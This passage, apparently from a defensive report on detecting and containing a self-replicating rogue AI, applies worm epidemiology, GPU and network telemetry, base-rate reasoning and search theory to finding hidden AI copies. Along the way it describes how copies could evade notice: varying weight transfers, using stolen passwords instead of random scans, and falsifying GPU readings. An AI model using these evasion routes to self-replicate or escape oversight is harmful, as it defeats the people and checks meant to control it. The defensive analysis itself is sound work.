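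Meeting the deadline depends on detecting an outbreak early, which requires covering far fewer machines than containing it does. Shakkottai and Srikant estimate that defenders would have had to monitor about 28,000 of the 360,000 vulnerable machines, or 8%, to detect the Code-Red outbreak within about 1.4 hours. But that worm was conspicuous because it probed addresses at random, and a quieter program would be harder to notice.

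### The speeds of Code-Red and Slammer

Conventional worms have already spread faster than human defenders could respond. The Code-Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, although a patch had been available for more than three weeks. Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked the worm by recording its probes to an unused block of internet addresses. They report in *Code-Red* (2002) that on 19 July 2001 it infected over 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, with a peak of more than 2,000 new machines a minute.

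Restarting a computer removed Code-Red but did not fix the flaw, and the worm probed so heavily that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. It stopped spreading at midnight only because its author had programmed it to stop. When it resumed on 1 August, it infected machines at about 275,000 addresses in a day.

The Slammer worm spread even faster in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with about 37 minutes for Code-Red. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in all. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour. This relieved congestion on their networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

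A self-replicating AI could not spread as fast as Slammer, whose entire 376-byte program fitted into a single network packet. The weights of the largest model in the Palisade tests take up over 300 million times as much space. Code-Red is a closer comparison, though it also spread faster than the AI would. In the most favourable laboratory case, with every attempt succeeding, the AI population would double every 54 minutes, fast enough that people working normal hours would miss most of the outbreak.

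Slammer was easy to notice because it kept generating heavy traffic. Its analysts warn that a worm that stopped once it had infected every vulnerable machine would have been much harder to clean up. Identifying the attack would have taken hours or days, and investigators might never have found many of the infected machines.

### How fast an internet-wide defence would have to react

After Code-Red, *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) examined the minimum that any system would have to achieve to contain such a worm. The study simulated a worm like Code-Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine probing ten random addresses a second, and counted the machines infected after 24 hours. Reaction time in the study covers detecting the worm, passing on the warning and activating the defence.

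Chance in the first few infections greatly affected how far the worm spread. With no defence, it had reached an average of 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, and no more than 80% in 95 of 100 outbreaks. The researchers judged each defence by the result it would achieve in 95% of runs, because a system designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

One study compared two defences against a worm, at first assuming that every machine on the internet took part. A blacklist, on which each infected machine had to be entered separately before others would ignore its traffic, kept infections to 1% only if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. A filter that recognised the worm's content could take up to two hours, because a single detection was enough to block every copy.

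The 20-minute limit follows from the same condition, R < 1. At ten probes a second, an infected machine in the simulation took about 20 minutes on average (1/*b*) to find its first victim. With full coverage, defenders had to blacklist each machine before it infected another. The filter allowed more time because it stopped all infected machines at once.

Blacklisting is probably the more realistic comparison for a rogue AI, because an AI that plans each attack as it goes may produce no fixed content to filter. The researchers note that filtering works no better than blacklisting in the extreme case of a worm that looks different on every machine. Defenders could still filter anything the copies have in common, such as a particular file they download.

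Faster worms left less time to react. At 100 probes a second, keeping infections to 10% required having the blacklist in place within three minutes or the filter within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes a second, even the filter had to be in place within about two minutes.

The researchers then dropped the assumption that everyone took part. They placed about 339,000 machines that Code-Red had infected on a map of the 2001 internet, which included more than 11,000 separately run networks. With a two-hour reaction time and filtering at the borders of customer networks in 75% of these networks, the worm still infected over 25% of vulnerable machines in a day. Filtering by the 40 best-connected internet providers kept the infected share below 5%, because they carry most of the traffic between other networks.

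Against a worm making 100 probes a second, the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18%, even when they reacted in less than a second. They covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but the worm spread through the remaining 0.3%. Similarly, under the coverage formula, defenders in the one-copy-a-day case would still need 96.7% coverage even if they responded instantly.

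*Internet Quarantine* concluded that a successful defence had to work automatically, react within minutes and cover nearly all routes. It had to react within minutes because scanning worms spread so quickly, and an AI that takes days to copy itself would leave people more time to act. The need for wide coverage applies better to AI, but providers can only drop traffic they recognise as malicious, and an AI that logs in with a stolen password or downloads weights from a public site may look much like an ordinary customer.

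### Racing a worm with patches and alerts

Defenders can also lower R by patching vulnerable machines while the outbreak is still growing, which leaves copies with fewer and fewer machines to move to. Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, studied networks in which dedicated servers alert each other, then filter traffic and distribute patches within their own part of the network. They showed that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate.

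A simplified version shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose that each infected machine would infect *b* others a day if every target were still vulnerable, that defenders patch the remaining vulnerable machines at a rate *m* per day, and that nobody cleans the infected ones. After *t* days, a share e^(−*mt*) of targets is still vulnerable, so the outbreak grows at the rate *b*e^(−*mt*). Adding up this growth over the whole outbreak gives *b*/*m*, and one infected machine eventually becomes:

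final number infected = e^(*b*/*m*)

If each infected machine infects one more a day and the patch rate is 0.5 per day, the outbreak ends at about seven machines. At a patch rate of 0.2, it ends at about 150. Halving the patch rate squares the final number, so at 0.1 the outbreak ends at about 22,000 machines, if there are that many to infect.

Owners have usually patched much more slowly than this. Dumitraș's measurements for Adobe Reader imply a patch rate of less than 0.005 per day. At that rate, even an AI making only one copy a week would run out of machines long before patching stopped it. Owners of machines infected by Code-Red patched faster, but still slowly. According to the *Code-Red* study, the share of these machines with the patch rose by about 1.5% a day in late July 2001, and went from 32% to 64% only after the worm began spreading again in August. By the middle of that month,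 owners had patched 66% of the affected machines in the United Kingdom and 13% of those in China.

Vojnovic and Ganesh were more optimistic about automatic patching, which they considered feasible if networks limit how fast a worm can scan. The patch rate needed to keep infections below a given number grows only logarithmically with the number of alert servers, so automatic patching can cover a large network without requiring an impossibly high patch rate.

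A patch can spread exponentially if each patched machine passes it on. Shakkottai and Srikant simulated this in their Code-Red model by letting machines that had signed up for updates fetch the patch from one another. When the patch could spread at up to twice the worm's rate, infections peaked at about 1,800 instead of 230,000, and the worm was gone in a little over five hours. When the patch and worm were equally fast, infections still reached about 110,000. The simulations started with a finished patch and only 25 infected machines.

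When detectors share alerts, a very small number of them can protect most of a network. *Analysis of the Worm Detection problem*, by Aspnes, Saia and colleagues, describes a system called Vigilante, in which a detector that is attacked produces a short proof that the exploited flaw exists. Other machines can check the proof automatically and block attacks on that flaw. In tests, detectors on 0.1% of machines kept infections to 5% of the vulnerable population. The coverage formula gives a far higher requirement, such as 98.3% in the one-copy-a-day case, because it counts each detection as stopping only one copy.

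A self-replicating AI would reduce this advantage, because closing one flaw lowers its success rate but may not bring it to zero. Alerts should work better against something that many copies depend on and cannot easily replace. For example, if copies are spreading through a company with one stolen administrator password, changing that password blocks this route for all of them, including copies nobody has found.

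## What reveals a copy, and how many alarms are false

Coverage and detection delay both depend on somebody noticing a copy. A copy has to obtain its weights, run a model and reach other machines, and all of this leaves traces. Ordinary AI work leaves much the same traces, so most of the alarms defenders investigate may be false.

### The signs, and who can see them

Air and colleagues expect a self-replicating agent to show itself through large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, network scanning and new model servers (the software that lets a model answer requests). The Toronto worm left other traces, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Its instances tried the same stolen passwords on machine after machine, installed their own login keys and sent regular check-in messages on unusual network ports. A copy running on a rented machine also creates charges on someone's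 bill.

| Sign | Who can see it | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of model weights | Network operator, cloud provider, the site offering the download | Staff moving models, backups |
| Heavy GPU use | Machine's owner, cloud provider | AI jobs, rendering, cryptocurrency mining |
| New model server | Machine's administrator | Developers trying out a model |
| Network scanning | The networks that receive the probes | Researchers, security companies, criminals |
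| Odd use of passwords or keys | Company's login system, cloud provider | Administrators' scripts, staff who are travelling |
| Unexplained bill | Account holder, cloud provider | A forgotten server, a job that ran too long |

How much a weight transfer stands out depends on the network. Copying the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B would take about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. That might be the largest transfer of the month at a small accounting firm, but it would be routine at an AI company. Smaller models stand out less on any network, and the one Saxton ran at home was only about the size of a large software update.

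Bills can also fail to reveal a copy. Two GPUs that together cost $8 an hour add about $5,800 a month, which a small business would notice when the invoice came. For a company that spends $1 million a month on GPUs, the increase would be only 0.6%. If the copy runs on a hijacked machine that the company owns, the only extra cost is electricity, and hardly anyone tracks electricity use closely enough to notice. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, found no vendor that measures the energy used by individual requests, and rated this kind of monitoring "speculative".

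Air and colleagues give four reasons why detection is difficult in practice. Their agents moved the weights by different methods in different runs and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Large model transfers and model servers are common wherever people work with AI. New copies can also appear faster than staff can investigate them by hand.

Other AIs may not leave the same traces as the Toronto worm. Its developers left out features that would have made it harder to detect, and they warn that its traces result from that choice.

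### Recognising AI work from power, processor and network readings

Several studies from 2026 tried to tell what a GPU is doing without looking at its software or data. Most were meant to help enforce rules on training large models, but a copy that has just arrived on a server does *inference* (running a finished model), so the results apply only in part.

The most relevant test is by Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. But the inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not text generation, which also takes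 up much of a working agent's time.

Every recent Nvidia GPU also reports its power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) sampled nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the largest data-centre cards, and distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. If a copy only does inference, the classifier's correct output is "not training", the same as for video rendering.

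A power meter at the entrance to a data centre could monitor thousands of GPUs. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, that training produces. Their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows. However, the data were simulated, and the training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. A copy on one or two GPUs would presumably be undetectable among the other machines, even if it were training.

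Network traffic can reveal which model a cloud service is running, even when the traffic is encrypted. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each model). A copy that runs its own model sends no such traffic. The method might work on infected machines that query a model elsewhere, as in the Toronto design, but the benchmark covers only cloud services.

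All these methods identify a type of work, but none shows whether anyone authorised it. They are most useful on machines that should not be running AI at all, such as a payroll server, where any inference means something is wrong. On a server bought for inference, the owner would have to compare the readings with a record of approved jobs.

An intruder with full control of a machine also controls the software that reports its GPU's condition, and so can falsify the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it on the hardware, which is practical in a data centre but not for home computers.

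### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security companies call the time between a break-in and its discovery the *dwell time*. The median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual review of break-ins investigated by Google's security firm Mandiant. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had infiltrated a company.

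Some intruders last much longer. Those using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives them hidden access, lasted an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The program runs on network equipment that cannot run standard monitoring software. Companies often keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can no longer see how it got in. In an AI outbreak, the same loss of logs would stop defenders from tracing where a copy came from and which machines it reached in its first months.

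A 14-day delay would be far too long to contain the AI in most of the cases considered so far. An AI that makes one new copy a week would make two before the typical discovery, so R would be about 2 even if defenders watched every machine. R would probably be higher, because a few intrusions last a year or more and pull the average delay above the median.

These figures may not transfer directly to AI. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attacker, usually because ransomware groups announce themselves to demand payment. A copy with nothing to demand would not announce itself. The figures also leave out undetected intrusions. But a model that keeps a GPU busy all day is easier to notice than a spy who logs in once a month. Detection can also be faster where a developer monitors its own models. A later section covers the alerts inside OpenAI in July 2026.

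### When almost every server is clean

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 servers host a copy, and that defenders have a very good test. It detects 99% of copies (its *sensitivity*) and gives a false alarm on only 0.1% of clean servers. If they test every server once:

- 100 × 0.99 = 99 copies set off an alarm.
- 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 clean servers also set off an alarm.

Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9%, are real. The test wrongly flags very few of the clean servers, but there are 9,999 clean servers for every infected one.

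The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (sensitivity / false-alarm rate)

Before the test, the odds that a server has a copy are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. An alarm multiplies them by 0.99/0.001 = 990, which brings them to about 1 to 10.

Existing classifiers have higher false-alarm rates than this. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9% of training runs and gave false alarms on 3.06% of other runs. In their data, 97% of its alarms were correct, largely because 62% of the runs were training. A test for copies with the same error rates would produce about 30,600 false alarms on the million servers, and only 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

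False alarms take time to check. At one hour per alarm, a team of 25 people would need about five and a half working days to check 1,099 alarms. A population of copies that doubled daily would grow about 45-fold in that time. If the team repeats the test daily, each run may also produce as many as 1,000 new false alarms.

Alarms become more reliable as an outbreak grows. With 10,000 copies among the million servers, 91% of alarms would be real. Alarms are therefore least reliable at the start, when there are few copies and stopping them would do the most good.

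Defenders can get the same improvement early on by testing a smaller group in which copies are more common. Suppose the logs of one confirmed copy lead to 1,000 other servers, 20 of which are infected. The test would then give about 20 real alarms and one false one. (The next section covers how to choose where to look first.)

### What a second test adds

A second test can eliminate most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and defenders use it on the 1,099 servers that set off the first alarm. It would confirm 98 of the 99 copies and clear all but one of the 1,000 clean servers. About 99% of the remaining alarms would be real, but defenders would miss one more copy.

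Two alarms are independent if a clean server that sets off the first is no more likely than any other clean server to set off the second. Often they aren't independent, because one innocent cause can set off several alarms. When an engineer sets up an open-weight model for a legitimate project, the server downloads a huge file, starts a model server and puts a heavy load on its GPU, all on the same afternoon.

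The next table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as a larger share of the 1,000 false alarms also sets off the second test. It assumes that the second test still confirms 98 copies.

| False alarms that also fail the second test | False alarms left | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 99% |
| 10% | 100 | 49% |
| 50% | 500 | 16% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 9% |

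The case in the last row has occurred in an experiment. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested ways to find AI agents that employees had installed without permission. The experiment ran 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs on one Windows workstation. The harmless programs included "behavioural twins", which acted like an agent but talked to a non-AI service. Two behaviour-based rules both flagged every twin, so using the second rule to check the first would not have cleared any of them.

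Canale and Soulis's own detector flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs. It also checked which outside service a program contacted and whether that service provided AI models. This is a different kind of evidence, so its errors have different causes. The check would help less against a copy that runs its own model and contacts no such service, although the detector also looks at installed software and settings. The experiment was small, and the researchers say it cannot be used to rank detectors.

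Repeating the same test over time has a similar limit. Kimpson and colleagues combined the results of consecutive five-minute windows, which kept false alarms to about 0.15% of facilities per day in their simulations. But some equipment that isn't training a model has a steady rhythm that resembles training, such as servers that process requests in regular batches. This equipment could set off the alarm in window after window, and further measurements would then increase confidence in the wrong result.

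Asking the person responsible for the machine would be a better second test. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* does something similar by showing the user a notice to acknowledge. An engineer who has just installed a model can say so, but nobody should recognise a model server that a copy installed. Asking is slow and depends on the answer being right, but a heavy GPU load doesn't make an honest engineer more likely to deny starting a job.

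### Watching unused internet addresses

Defenders can also detect copies from outside, when the copies probe other machines. One way is to use a *network telescope*, a block of internet addresses that no machine uses. Any traffic that arrives there is a mistake, a scan or a side effect of an attack elsewhere.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, worked out how much a telescope of a given size will see. If it covers a share *p* of all addresses and a machine probes *n* addresses at random, the probability that at least one probe reaches it is:

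P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that every probe misses. A telescope that covers 1% of addresses has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 random probes, but only an 18% chance of catching at least one of 20.

Network telescopes, which monitor traffic to unused addresses, were excellent for studying worms like Code-Red, which probed addresses at random. If a machine sends ten probes a second to random addresses, a telescope covering 1/256 of all addresses receives the first one after about 26 seconds on average. A telescope 256 times smaller takes about 1.8 hours. An AI that makes only a few attempts on chosen targets is much harder to detect this way.

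Telescopes have also become smaller, because unused addresses are now scarce and valuable. Degen, Kempen and colleagues compared three of them in April 2025 in *Through a Smaller Lens*. The largest, run by the University of California San Diego, had lost 34% of its addresses in ten years, and Merit's had lost 96%. The San Diego telescope now covers about 0.254% of addresses, so it has a 53% chance of catching at least one of 300 random probes and a 5% chance of catching at least one of 20.

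Many copies together are easier to notice than one. If 100 copies each made 20 random probes, the San Diego telescope would almost certainly receive at least one probe, though from only about five of the copies. Somebody would still have to recognise those few packets as unusual among the 3.3 to 4.4 billion that the telescope received per hour in the hours Degen and colleagues sampled.

The formula also applies only if targets are chosen at random. An AI that picks machines because they offer a useful service, or because it has found a password for them, has no reason to contact an empty address, so the telescope would record nothing, however many attempts the AI made. Random probing is also impractical under IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, because a single subnet has 2^64 addresses. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners* (2025) notes that the operator of a public IPv6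 network may see almost no such traffic.

Decoys inside a company's own network could do better. If a network has 33 real machines and five decoys that look just like them, and a copy picks its targets at random, each attempt has a 13% chance of hitting a decoy. Over 20 attempts, the chance of hitting at least one is 94%. There would be few false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy.

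### Where to put the sensors

An early warning system has to distinguish the start of an outbreak from constant background scanning. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) proposed looking for a trend in the number of scans instead of a high count. A count that grows by the same factor every hour suggests that something is replicating, while a burst of scans may mean nothing.

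Zou and colleagues estimated this growth with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate with each noisy new measurement. In simulations of Code-Red and Slammer, they also corrected for infected machines that the sensors had missed. For example, if sensors cover 1% of addresses and each copy makes 20 random probes, 18 visible sources imply about 100 copies. The method would need changes for an AI that spreads like the Toronto worm, whose numbers grew roughly linearly.

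The position of the sensors matters as well as their number. Some worms don't choose addresses evenly. The 2003 worm Blaster scanned them in sequence, so a single large block of sensors could miss it for a long time. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2005), in *The Monitoring And Early Detection Of Internet Worms*, showed that spreading the monitored addresses as widely as possible is crucial against such worms.

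Leskovec, Krause and colleagues studied sensor placement more generally in *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (2007), using water pipes and blogs as examples. They simulated many outbreaks and measured how many each possible set of sensors would detect, how soon, and how much damage would be done first. Each additional sensor helps less than it would in a smaller set, because the others already detect some of what it detects.

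This property makes it effective to choose the best single sensor, then repeatedly add the one that contributes most to those already chosen. Suppose sensor A detects 50 of 100 simulated outbreaks, B detects 45 and C detects 30. A also detects 40 of B's outbreaks and five of C's. After A is chosen, C is the better second sensor because it adds 25 outbreaks, while B adds five. When all sensors cost the same, this method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of what the best possible set would.

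The guarantee applies only to the outbreaks in the simulation. Engineers know which way water flows through their pipes, but nobody has observed how a rogue AI would move through real networks. Until someone has, defenders could start by monitoring places that many kinds of outbreak would pass through. A company's central login system is a good candidate because it handles every attempt to log in there with a stolen company password, including attempts from unmonitored machines.

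## Which machines to search first

Even with well-placed sensors, staff usually have more suspect machines than they have time to inspect. They have to decide where to start and how long to search one place before moving on. Navies face the same decision when they hunt a submarine with a few aircraft, and the mathematics they use, *search theory*, can also be applied to servers.

Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) traces the field to Bernard Koopman and others in a US Navy research group, who had established many of its basic concepts by spring 1942. Koopman wrote up the wartime results in a 1946 report, which was still confidential when he finished publishing the theory in a journal (Koopman, 1957). Lawrence Stone spent seven weeks at sea advising the search for the lost submarine Scorpion, and later extended the theory in his 1975 book *Theory of Optimal Search*. The searchers eventually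 found the wreck within 200 yards of the spot the analysts' map had marked as most likely, according to INFORMS's profile of Stone, *Search Theory* (2017).

### How effort turns into a chance of finding something

A search plan starts from a *prior*, the probability that the target is in each place before anyone looks. It also needs a limit on the total effort and a *detection function*, which gives the chance that a given amount of effort spent searching a place will find the target if it is there.

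Koopman derived the usual detection function by imagining an aircraft that flies at random over an area *A*. It sees everything within a strip of width *W*, and it flies a distance *L*. If we cut its path into *N* short pieces, each has a chance of about *WL*/(*NA*) of revealing the target. The chance that every piece misses is (1 − *WL*/*NA*)^*N*, which approaches e^(−*WL*/*A*) as the pieces get shorter. Writing *x* for the time spent and *a* for the detection rate gives:

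chance of finding a target that is there = 1 − e^(−*ax*)

If the target is present and the detection rate is 1 per day, a search has a 63% chance of finding it within one day and an 86% chance within two. Each further day has a 63% chance of finding a target that the earlier days missed. A group of servers ten times as large takes ten times as long to search equally well, so its detection rate is a tenth as high.

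Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, calls the random path a conservative but realistic assumption, because navigation errors make even a systematic search partly random. The assumption suits staff who look through logs and running programs by hand, since they overlook some things and check others twice. Some searches need a more general function in its place, such as the one De Guenin (1961) uses in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, and Engler gives mining and oil exploration as examples. The random path also poorly fits an automatic scan that reports nothing until it has finished.

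### Dividing the effort

If *p*ᵢ is the prior for place *i*, *a*ᵢ its detection rate and *x*ᵢ the time spent there, the overall chance of success is the sum over all places of *p*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)). A little more time in place *i* raises this chance at the rate:

*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢe^(−*a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

The rate falls as the search of that place goes on. If it were higher in one place than in another that the staff were also searching, they could do better by moving some time from the second to the first. In the best plan, the rate is therefore the same in every place they search. Calling this common value λ (lambda) and solving for the time gives:

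*x*ᵢ = (1/*a*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ/λ)

This applies only where *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ is greater than λ. Any other place gets no time, because its first minute is worth less than another minute elsewhere. λ is the value that makes the times add up to the total available.

Suppose a company believes one copy is still running, with probability 0.6 in the GPU cluster, 0.3 on the office servers and 0.1 in the test lab. The detection rate is 1 per day in each place, and the staff have two days to search. If they search only the first two places, ln(0.6/λ) + ln(0.3/λ) must equal 2, which makes λ about 0.156. The lab's probability of 0.1 is below this, so they were right to leave the lab out.

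| Plan | Cluster (days) | Offices (days) | Lab (days) | Chance of finding the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.588 |
| In proportion to the priors | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.573 |
| Likeliest place only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.519 |
| Even split | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.487 |

The staff lose little by dividing their time in proportion to the priors, but considerably more by searching only the most likely place. The best order also depends on the detection rate. If the lab had only a few machines and a detection rate of 5 per day, its score *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ would be 0.5, which would put it ahead of the offices even though it is only a third as likely to have the copy.

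These probabilities are only as good as the priors. If the three places were equally likely, the "best" split would find the copy with probability 0.41, compared with 0.49 for the even split. Nobody has records of enough similar outbreaks to estimate the priors from frequencies, so they have to be subjective. Stone recalled in the INFORMS profile that Koopman objected to subjective probabilities, but Stone thought the theory was hard to apply without them.

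### After a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing also changes the probabilities of where the copy is. In the example, the chance that the copy is in the cluster and the staff missed it is 0.6 × e^(−1.35), or 0.156. For the offices it is also 0.156, and for the unsearched lab it is still 0.1. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.379 for the cluster, 0.379 for the offices and 0.243 for the lab.

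If the staff get more time, they should split it evenly between the cluster and the offices for the next 0.89 days and then start on the lab as well. This is the same division they would have reached by planning for the longer search from the start. Engler notes that Koopman had already shown this for two places. The staff therefore don't need to know in advance how long they can keep searching, as long as the copy stays where it is. (When they can safely stop is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

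The update can go badly wrong if the search worked less well than the staff thought. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ships listened for the locator beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing, and two sonar searches of the seabed also failed. French investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to combine all the evidence into one map, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014).

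Their prior was a weighted mixture of three scenarios. The first, with a weight of 0.35, made every point within 40 nautical miles of the last known position equally likely. The second, also weighted 0.35, used the distances in nine earlier accidents. The third, weighted 0.3, traced floating bodies back along the currents. They then reduced the probability of each area according to how well searchers had covered it. For the beacon search, they estimated that a pass within range had a 77% chance of hearing at least one beacon, so each such pass cut the probability of a spot to 23% of its previous value.

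The wreck lay in the area the ships had covered, and both beacons had probably failed. Because the team doubted the beacons, it had drawn a second map that ignored the beacon search and put the wreck in a high-probability area. Searchers found it in 2011 after one week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that anyone who had treated the covered area as cleared would never have found it.

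Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together. The same calculation works for servers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company's scanning tool cannot detect this AI at all. After the failed two-day search, that chance rises to 38%. The AI is still most likely to be in the cluster (46%), followed by the offices (35%) and the lab (19%). Searching the cluster again with a different tool may then be a better use of the third day than starting on the lab.

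### When a missed copy makes more copies

The calculation so far treats finding the copy as equally valuable wherever it is. In an outbreak, the staff search for a copy to prevent further copies, and how many they prevent depends on where they find it. Let *h*ᵢ be the number of future copies that a missed copy in place *i* would lead to. The staff can then use the same rule with *p*ᵢ*h*ᵢ instead of *p*ᵢ.

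Suppose the company often reinstalls machines in the cluster and offices, so a copy there would last three days, but a copy in the lab would last 30. If copies reproduce at the same rate everywhere, one in the lab would do ten times as much harm as one elsewhere. The lab's weight rises from 0.1 to 1, and the best plan gives the lab 1.24 of the two days, the cluster 0.73 and the offices only 0.03.

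This plan has a lower chance of finding the copy, 0.391 instead of 0.588. But if a missed copy in the cluster or offices makes one more copy and a missed copy in the lab makes ten, the expected number of new copies falls from 1.31 to 0.87. Counting only direct copies understates the difference, because if the new copies also go undetected, the harm grows exponentially with the time they have left.

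The US Coast Guard's planning software makes a similar trade-off. INFORMS gives the example of somebody who may be in a life raft or in the water. Looking for the raft first would probably give a better chance of finding the person, but looking in the water first gives a better chance of finding them alive.

Time also matters, because a copy keeps replicating while staff are busy elsewhere. When staff have to inspect machines one at a time, they can each time choose the one with the highest current probability of detection per hour of work. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) credits this rule to David Blackwell.

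Suppose server A has a 30% chance of hosting a copy and takes six hours to inspect, while server B has a 10% chance and takes one hour. If an inspection always finds a copy that is there, the chance of finding one per hour of inspection is 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, so B should be searched first. If a copy on A would reproduce three times as fast as one on B, weighting by reproduction rate raises A's score to 0.15, and A should be searched first.

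### What weed surveys add

Ecologists have worked out this kind of search in detail for invasive species, which also spread if missed. Surveys had typically concentrated on the places where a species was most likely to be. In *Streamlining 'search and destroy'*, Hauser and McCarthy (2009) also considered how easy the species is to detect and control in each place and how much damage it would do there.

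The formula appears in Hauser, McCarthy and colleagues' slides, *Resource allocation for efficient environmental management*. If we measure the harm *h*ᵢ in hours of searching that would cost as much, a site is worth searching only if *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ is more than 1, and the best time to spend there is:

*x*ᵢ = (1/*a*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ)

This is the earlier rule with λ equal to 1, because an hour of searching is worthwhile if it prevents at least an hour's worth of harm. Suppose that missing a copy leads to 500 hours of clean-up for a company and that the detection rate is 1 per hour. A server with a one-in-1,000 chance of hosting a copy scores 0.5, which is below λ, so it isn't worth searching. At one in 100, it should be searched for 1.6 hours, and at one in ten, for 3.9 hours. Once a server is worth searching, each tenfold rise in the probability adds only 2.3 hours.

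If the budget doesn't cover all the planned searches and the detection rates are equal, every site loses the same number of hours, so the sites with the shortest planned searches are the first to be dropped.

Hauser and colleagues applied the method to orange hawkweed, an invasive plant on the Bogong High Plains in Australia. They combined a map of where it was likely to grow with a map of which ground was easy to search (grassy) and which was hard (shrubby). The predicted probability of hawkweed was no more than 5% at any site. The slides also show that the chance of finding hawkweed rose with the hours spent searching each hectare. A security team could measure its own detection rate by having a colleague install a harmless model on a few machines and timing how long the others take to find it.

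According to the slides, uncertainty about the inputs favours spreading effort more widely. This applies strongly to a rogue AI, because every input is currently a guess. The ecological formula is also limited here because it assigns each site a fixed harm and does not account for the invader moving between sites during the search.

Epanchin-Niell, Haight and colleagues (2012) note in *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes* that searching less leads to higher costs later, because the invader grows and spreads before anyone detects it. They add that many landscapes face continual new arrivals. A company that has cut off the source of a rogue AI outbreak can do most of its searching in the first few days, but if copies keep coming in from outside, it needs to keep searching at a steadier rate.

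### Getting priors from traced connections

A copy that the staff have already found is usually the best source of priors. Suppose its logs record two attempts to take over machine A and one to take over machine B, but not whether they succeeded. In the Toronto worm experiment, 32% of attempts ended with a new instance running. At that rate, and if attempts succeed independently, A has a 54% chance of hosting a copy (1 − 0.68²) and B has a 32% chance. If a copy on B would by now have tried once to take over a third machine, C, then C's chance is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%.

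Even C is about 1,000 times as likely to host a copy as a random server in the earlier example of 100 copies among a million servers, so an alarm there is much less likely to be false. C's chance also depends on what the staff find on B. It rises from 10% to 32% if B has a copy, and falls to the background level if B is clean.

When there are thousands of machines, a computer has to do this updating. In *Epidemic mitigation by statistical inference from contact tracing data*, Baker, Biazzo and colleagues (2020) developed methods for COVID-19 that estimate each person's probability of infection from recent contacts, test results and symptoms. Health authorities would then give a fixed number of tests each day to the people with the highest probabilities. The paper compared this with a version of ordinary contact tracing that ranked people by how many confirmed cases they had met.

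They tested the methods on a detailed simulation of 500,000 people, starting with 50 infections and intervening after ten days. The more accurate of their two methods, *belief propagation*, repeatedly updates each person's estimated chance of infection using the estimates for people they have met, until the estimates settle. With 1,000 tests a day and quarantine for the whole household of anyone who tested positive, it stopped the epidemic after 75 days. It did much better than ordinary contact tracing, which did better than random testing. The method ranked people by their chance of having been infected recently, because recent infections are at the edge of the outbreak, where it is still spreading.

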